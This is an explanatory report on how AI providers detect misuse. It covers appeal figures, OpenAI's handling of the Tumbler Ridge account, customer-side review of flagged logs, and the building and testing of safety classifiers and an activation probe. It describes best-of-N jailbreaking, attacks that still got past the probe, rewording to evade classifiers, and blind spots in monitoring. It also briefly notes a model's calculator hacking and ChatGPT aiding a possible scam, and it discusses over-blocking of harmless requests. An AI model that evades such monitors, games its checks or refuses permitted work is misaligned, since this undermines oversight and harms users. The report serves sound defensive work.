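### What ban and appeal figures reveal

Appeals are the main public evidence of how often a provider punishes the wrong people. Anthropic reports that it reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4%. Those reversals equal about 11% of the appeals it received.

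Neither percentage is the true error rate. The first counts everyone who didn't appeal as correctly banned. Applying the second to every ban would imply about 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably too many, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Anthropic's reviewers may also have rejected some valid appeals or accepted some false ones.

The trend is equally hard to interpret. The share of bans that Anthropic reversed has tripled since the second half of 2025, which could mean that it makes more mistakes or has become better at correcting them. The totals also combine every kind of ban, so they can't show how often people misjudge a flagged cluster.

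OpenAI lets users appeal too, but its April 2026 description of the process includes no counts. The suspension totals in its EU report include warnings, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's ban totals.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Even when reviewers correctly identify a violation, deciding what to do next can be harder. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026, according to Canadian authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself.

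OpenAI's automated systems flagged a single account, not a cluster. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to a lawsuit cited in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning."

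O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, explained in a letter to the Canadian government why the company had not reported the account to the police. Human reviewers considered both whether the account had broken the rules and whether to report it. They found a violation and OpenAI banned the account, but the company did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that its rule for referrals required.

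Accounts differ on who made that decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert* (2026) describes a debate among about a dozen employees, who decided against a referral, while The Decoder attributes the decision to management. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Bond reports that OpenAI denies that the head of that team took part or that public relations played any role. The lawsuits' claims are still allegations, and OpenAI's quoted denials do not settle whether the investigators recommended a referral.

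After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system meant to detect people who return after a ban, but discovered the account only after her name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. The company also changed how it decides when to refer accounts to the police. An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, said the company might tell the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others." The newer rule still refers to imminent and credible risk, but reviewers no longer need to find a stated target, method and time. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The company had adopted some of these before the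 meeting with Canadian ministers that prompted the letter.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would also apply the new criteria to old cases, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, OpenAI did not confirm this.

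We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, and hindsight makes it easier to see what a rule should have caught. If one in 1,000 people who describe shootings to a chatbot were planning an attack, a rule that reported them all would send the police to 999 others for every person planning an attack, including novelists and people with disturbing thoughts they would never act on. A rule that required stronger evidence would protect those people but miss some attackers who reveal little.

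Canadian commentators disagree about how to handle this. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) would rather make companies disclose more about their practices than have them report more users. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that restricting access to AI services would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behavior. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

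OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. The company gave no earlier figure, so we can't tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. To judge the criteria, we would also need to know how many cases reviewers considered and how many referrals turned out to involve a real threat.

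### Who may read the conversations

All of this requires stored conversations. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which began with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, extended review to business customers whose data the company had previously discarded. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of what the company hoped to catch. In this technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If a system discards each request after checking it, it can't detect that the attempts are related.

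By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic said in June that the reviewers' software also prevented copying and downloading. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer.

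Many customers in regulated industries found even this hard to accept. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see confidential financial information, privileged legal documents or reports on a drug's safety. If Anthropic also stored this data, these companies might have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they objected to who would do the review rather than to being reviewed.

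Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's newer alternative to this rule, therefore gives the reviewer's job to the customer. The process has four steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's replies in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems read recent traffic and look for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
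3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security staff collect the report, look up the conversations and decide what to do.

An organization that reviews its own flagged clusters can make better decisions about them. A bank's security team can find out whether an employee had permission to attack a test server, while an outside reviewer would have to guess. The team can also check a random sample without showing anyone's work to another company.

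The customer has to provide enough trained people to review the alerts, because alerts don't protect anyone if they are neglected. If the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse, the warning could go to people who want to hide it. Anthropic limits the service to eligible organizations, which should make this less likely. According to Help Net Security, the company has not disclosed how far back the monitoring looks, so outsiders cannot tell whether an attacker could avoid detection by spreading requests over several weeks.

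### What nobody may see across customers

Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the stored conversations, which only automated systems can access. Pogorelec explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company operates these automated safeguards, and all the data stays within its environment.

This could leave no one able to recognize a scheme that uses stolen accounts at many companies. Each company's security team might receive one minor alert and dismiss it as an employee's experiment, while a reviewer who saw all the alerts in the same week would probably recognize a campaign. The danger is realistic, since Anthropic described an operation in September 2026 that targeted roughly 50 organizations and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

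Anthropic argues that detecting sophisticated misuse requires comparing data across time and accounts. It did not specify in its announcement of the new system whether it will compare different customers' accounts. If customers agreed, Anthropic could compare their Safety Cases instead of their conversations, which might reveal matching alerts without exposing what anybody wrote. OpenAI faces a similar question, because in August 2026 it introduced its own option for customers to store monitoring data, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

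The arrangement also limits what Anthropic can learn from a confirmed case, because Anthropic does not use the stored conversations to train models or classifiers. A bank's security team could uncover a new kind of attack without giving Anthropic any examples for detecting it elsewhere.

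## How reviewed clusters improve safety classifiers

Removing the accounts in an abusive cluster stops one group of people. If the provider also corrects its safety classifiers using what its reviewers learned, it can block the same requests from anyone who tries them later. Clusters expose mistakes in existing classifiers and supply examples for new ones.

### Comparing concern scores with classifier flags

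Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They clustered a random sample of 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from October 31 to November 13, 2024. For each cluster, they averaged the concern scores, from 1 to 5, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given the conversations, and calculated the flag rate, the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

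Across clusters, the two averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.71, where 1 means the points all lie on an upward straight line and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so a straight line would account for about half of the variation in flag rates. The clusters farthest from that line are worth inspecting.

Each cluster falls into one of four quadrants:

| | Low flag rate | High flag rate |
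|---|---|---|
| High concern score | Possible false negatives, such as a cluster of requests for explicit content | Agreement that the cluster is harmful, such as "ethically unconstrained" role-play |
| Low concern score | Agreement that the cluster is harmless, such as legal discussions | Possible false positives, such as advice on choosing a profile picture |

To find more false positives, the researchers clustered only the flagged conversations and looked for clusters with low concern scores. Many were requests for help with résumés and job applications. These documents contain a lot of personal information, as do attempts to target or track people, which Anthropic prohibits. The classifiers also flagged programming questions about security or networking, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. The researchers illustrate the game statistics with an invented list of a knight's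 weapons, attacks and damage.

The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content, even though Anthropic's policy covers them. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster named "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" and 31% in another named "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes." Claude may have refused requests that the classifiers missed, and Anthropic also had other classifiers that the study left out.

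Anthropic already had rules about explicit content and about tracking people, so these were unanticipated failures of existing checks rather than unanticipated harms. Such failures are closer to the older meaning of "unknown unknowns" in machine learning.

### Why a person has to settle the disagreement

For this analysis, Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer. This is reasonable for choosing which clusters to inspect, and the score ranked conversations much as people did. But a model produces the score and can be wrong. The score also measures urgency rather than whether the user broke a rule, so a conversation can correctly receive a high concern score and no flag.

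The flag rate doesn't settle the matter either. Imagine that a reviewer reads 100 conversations from the role-play cluster, 31 of which the classifiers flagged. The reviewer agrees with 28 of those flags. What the low flag rate means then depends on the other 69 conversations:

| Violations among the 69 unflagged conversations | Recall | What the provider should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 out of 58, or 48% | The classifiers miss about half of the violations |
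| 3 | 28 out of 31, or 90% | Most of the role-play was allowed, and the classifiers work fairly well |

Cluster averages can also hide a classifier's mistakes. If 30 of a cluster's 100 conversations are harmful and the classifier flags 30 harmless ones instead, its flag rate still matches the true rate of harm.

Both measures may be wrong even when they agree. The keyword requests from the 2024 spam network, for example, would probably have fallen in the harmless quadrant. Comparing the measures is therefore a good way to find classifier errors that a second model can detect, but it is much less useful for finding harms that neither model detects. To find those, the provider still needs an analyst who notices something odd.

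### From a cluster to a classifier

Imagine a provider that has never built a check for fake customer reviews. It could turn a discovery into a classifier in eight steps:

1. **Discovery.** An analyst notices a large cluster named "Write varied five-star reviews for local businesses."
2. **Human confirmation.** Reviewers read a random sample and find that many users are inventing customers.
3. **Written definition.** Policy staff prohibit reviews by invented customers that are meant for publication. They allow people to review things they bought, designers to write sample text, and researchers to study fake reviews.
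4. **Labeled examples.** People apply the definition to conversations from the cluster and from harmless clusters nearby.
5. **Classifier.** Engineers give the definition to a general model as a prompt, or train a specialized model on the examples.
6. **Testing on harmless traffic.** They measure how often the classifier flags people who have done nothing wrong.
7. **Deployment.** The classifier starts to check live requests.
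8. **New clustering.** Analysts cluster the traffic that the classifier did not flag, to see what it still misses.

Anthropic has described parts of this process. According to Sumers and colleagues, its staff used reviewers' decisions to revise the prompt that rates the harm in account summaries. Tamkin and colleagues present the classifier errors they found as opportunities for improvement, but do not report how the classifiers performed after any changes.

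The written definition alone can greatly improve detection, just as a report of the exploit was enough for Claude Opus 4.6 to recognize the copied software fix as a problem. A general model with a good definition may therefore be able to detect a new harm before the provider has enough examples to train a specialized model.

Definitions for difficult subjects can be long. In 2026, Anthropic published the categories that the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 were meant to distinguish:

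| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
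| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow |

Anthropic also lists related subjects that these classifiers do not cover, such as cheating in games and scams that involve no malware. Boundaries this specific make it more likely that two people will give the same request the same label.

The harmless examples in step 4 matter as much as the harmful ones. A classifier trained only on fake reviews and random conversations could learn to flag anything that mentions five stars, so it also needs examples of honest reviews.

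A random sample is also not enough for the test in step 6. If one conversation in 3,000 contains Dungeons & Dragons statistics, a random sample of 3,000 will include about one. A classifier could block every such conversation and still have an overall false-positive rate of only about 0.03%. The provider can catch such errors by testing each relevant harmless cluster separately and by keeping conversations that earlier classifiers wrongly flagged permanently in the test.

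OpenAI uses a similar process to find mistakes by its own models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that read conversations in which the user's mood got worse and look for anything the assistant did wrong. Their findings are then grouped by theme. OpenAI tested the judges against labels from human experts, and newer models performed better. The findings can also expose gaps in OpenAI's written rules for its models.

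A problem that nobody was tracking before a model's release can later be measured routinely, as happened with calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) includes it among 19 categories whose rates OpenAI estimates in real use. Calculator hacking is a failure of the model rather than misuse by a person, but a previously unknown misuse could become a known problem in the same way.

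### When automatic blocking becomes defensible

A flagged cluster is a poor basis for automatic penalties partly because nobody knows how often the flags are wrong. Once the provider has a definition and a tested classifier, it can estimate whether automatic blocking does more good than harm. Blocking is worthwhile if:

p · r · H > (1 − p) · f · C

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the classifier's recall, and f is its false-positive rate. H is the harm prevented by blocking one harmful request, and C is the harm caused by refusing one harmless request.

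Suppose one request in 10,000 is for fake reviews, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 90 and wrongly block about 1,000. For the classifier to do more good than harm, the benefit of blocking one request for fake reviews would have to be more than about 11 times the harm of blocking one harmless request.

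That is almost the same ratio as in the earlier example of banning every account in the flagged clusters, and about 92% of the blocks would still be mistakes. But C is now the harm from one refused request, perhaps a minute of annoyance, instead of the loss of an account. The classifier also classifies each request by its own content, so nobody is blocked merely for resembling other people. For a minor harm such as fake reviews, the provider might still prefer a milder response, such as adding an instruction to the system prompt. These reasons for blocking requests would not justify automatically banning everyone whose request was blocked.

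Some confirmed harms should never be used to train request-level classifiers. A classifier trained on the 2024 spam network's requests, for example, would also block honest bloggers. To catch abuse that depends on coordination, the provider has to keep looking for patterns across accounts.

### What a million labels can achieve

A recent cybersecurity monitor shows how well a specialized classifier can work when its builders have a clear definition and a great many labels. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris Cyber Probe, which the AI company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe reads Beam's activations, the numbers that Beam computes internally as it processes each token, whereas most monitors use a second language model to read the text of a conversation.

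The probe works in three steps:

1. It takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam for each token and reduces them to 64 features.
2. It combines those features with a running memory of the conversation so far.
3. It produces a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold.

The probe uses activations that Beam already computes, so it adds little work. With 64 simultaneous users and an additional processor for the probe, Beam's output slowed by 0.6%.

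To train the probe, the researchers divided 52,387 conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. About half of the conversations came from real deployments, and most of the rest were artificial attacks. An AI judge answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk and labeled it harmful or harmless. If the judge was uncertain and the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabeled. This produced 1,041,072 labeled chunks, 22% of them harmful.

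The researchers compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set, then measured the results on new conversations:

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
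| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's main advantage was locating the harm. The two monitors were almost equally good at detecting that a conversation contained harm, but the probe found many more of the harmful chunks. Part of that gap could be because the probe flags more chunks in general. But it also did better when the researchers compared the two at matching false-positive rates, across a range of rates, so this is not the whole explanation. Locating harm precisely matters for automatic blocking because the provider can then stop one dangerous step and let the rest of the work continue.

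The labels were essential to this result. Detection kept improving as the researchers added training data, with no clear plateau at one million chunks. They also trained versions with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk. These were slightly better at recognizing harmful conversations but far worse at finding the harmful requests within them. At finding those requests, they scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the versions trained on labeled chunks scored about 0.9.

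Artificial examples could not fully replace real ones. At the same thresholds, the probe wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless conversations from real deployments and 2.5% of harmless artificial ones. Reviewed clusters could help by showing a provider which parts of its real traffic most need labels.

The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of traffic. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions with coding agents. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the probe caught 94% of those, about one in seven of its flags would be correct. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the same harmless sessions, but it judged whole sessions instead of monitoring every token.

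The study's results are for a harm that security experts have studied for decades, and no provider would have a million labels for a misuse that an analyst discovered last week. The probe also works only with Beam and one fixed policy, so the company would have to train another for a different model or a new rule. A provider would probably do best to start with a prompted model and train a specialized classifier as it collects labels.

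### How the loop can go wrong

A provider can badly overestimate a classifier if it labels only the conversations that the classifier flagged, because reviewers can find false positives but never see the violations that the classifier missed. Training on the same labels carries this selection bias into the next version, which will learn mostly from cases that the old one could already catch. If the old version missed translations of explicit content, for example, the new one may miss them too.

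Clusters can reduce this bias by showing reviewers which unflagged conversations to read. In this invented example, a provider has one million conversations and reads a random sample from each of three groups:

| Group | Conversations | Number read | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 900 |
| Unflagged, in suspicious clusters | 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 500 |
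| All others | 989,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Between 0 and about 3,000 |

If the provider counted only the flagged conversations, the classifier would seem to have caught every violation. Including the suspicious clusters lowers its estimated recall to 64% (900 out of 1,400). The last group makes this estimate much less certain. By the rule of three, finding no violations in a sample of 1,000 conversations is still consistent with a rate of about 0.3%, or roughly 3,000 violations, so the true recall could be as low as 20%. Reviewing clusters finds some of the violations the classifier missed, but the provider also has to sample the traffic that looks harmless.

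The method for finding problems can introduce the same bias. OpenAI's judges started from conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and these were about twice as likely to break the company's rules for its models. This method can miss a scammer who is happy with the assistant's work and so shows no distress. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch," the judges detected a conversation in which ChatGPT helped a user write increasingly desperate messages asking someone for money, which may have been a scam. They detected it only because they wrongly attributed the distress in those messages to the user.

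Labeling errors can also spread to the classifier. If reviewers mistake penetration testers for criminals, a classifier trained on their decisions will make the same mistake. Testing it against more labels from the same reviewers won't expose the problem, because those labels contain the same error. The same thing happens if a provider uses concern scores both to train a classifier and to check it.

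AI judges make such errors too. Within harmful conversations, the Iris probe flagged 21% of the chunks that the judge had labeled harmless. Alfano and colleagues read some of these, and many of the ones they read appeared to be harmful. The probe's true false-positive rate may therefore be lower than reported. But the researchers left uncertain chunks out of the evaluation, so the 93.1% detection rate applies only to cases that the judge found reasonably clear. To limit these problems, a provider could have people relabel a random sample, including uncertain cases, without seeing the original labels.

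Users will also change their behavior once a classifier starts to block them. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam to see how many the probe would have caught. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors they tested. The attacks came from an automated system that had never received feedback from the probe. Someone who could see which requests the live system blocked would probably find more ways past it.

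A fall in flags after deployment could mean that people have given up or that they have found wording the classifier misses. New clusters can help distinguish these explanations. For example, if a cluster of "customer success stories" appears in the unflagged traffic just as requests for reviews disappear, users may be asking for the same reviews under another name.

Finally, a definition can be too broad. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of this in Fable 5's classifiers, which block many low-risk requests and some benign ones so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger than for earlier models. A larger margin can be reasonable for cyberattacks, where a single miss could be very harmful, but the same margin for fake reviews would frustrate many honest customers for little benefit. The provider should choose the margin separately for each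 harm and count the people it blocks.

### How to measure the loop

The most useful measure is the time from a harm's first occurrence to coverage. Coverage should begin when the classifier reaches an agreed recall and false-positive rate on real traffic, since a classifier that misses nearly everything protects nobody. Suppose people start requesting fake reviews on March 1, and the provider responds on these dates:

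| Stage | Date | Days since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst notices the cluster | April 10 | 40 |
| Reviewers confirm the harm | April 14 | 44 |
| Staff finish the definition and labels | April 28 | 58 |
| The classifier reaches the agreed standard | May 5 | 65 |

At 50 harmful requests a day, about 3,250 would get through in the 65 days before the classifier covered them. Finding the harm took 40 of those days, so the provider would gain more by clustering its traffic more often than by hiring extra labelers.

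The first date may be hard to establish. The provider can look for earlier cases by running the finished classifier on old conversations, but only those it has kept. With 30 days of stored data, a search on April 10 would go back only to March 11 and miss the first ten days. A provider that reports such times should also report how far back it could search.

It should also measure whether the harm became less common, which can take a very large sample. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure has to occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. Detecting a change takes a larger sample. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations and the classifier halves it, the expected count in 100,000 conversations falls from ten to five, which could easily be chance. In two million conversations, it would fall from 200 to 100, which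 would be clear evidence that the rate fell.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated system that the company built to search for weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission to Anthropic's bug bounties in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. This makes it faster to test classifiers for known harms, but it doesn't help discover harms that no classifier covers.

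Anthropic also aims to have a system by January 1, 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. This could greatly shorten the time between noticing a pattern and confirming it. But if models confirm the harm, label the examples and grade the classifier, an error they share could go undetected at every step, so people would still need to check a sample of the system's decisions.
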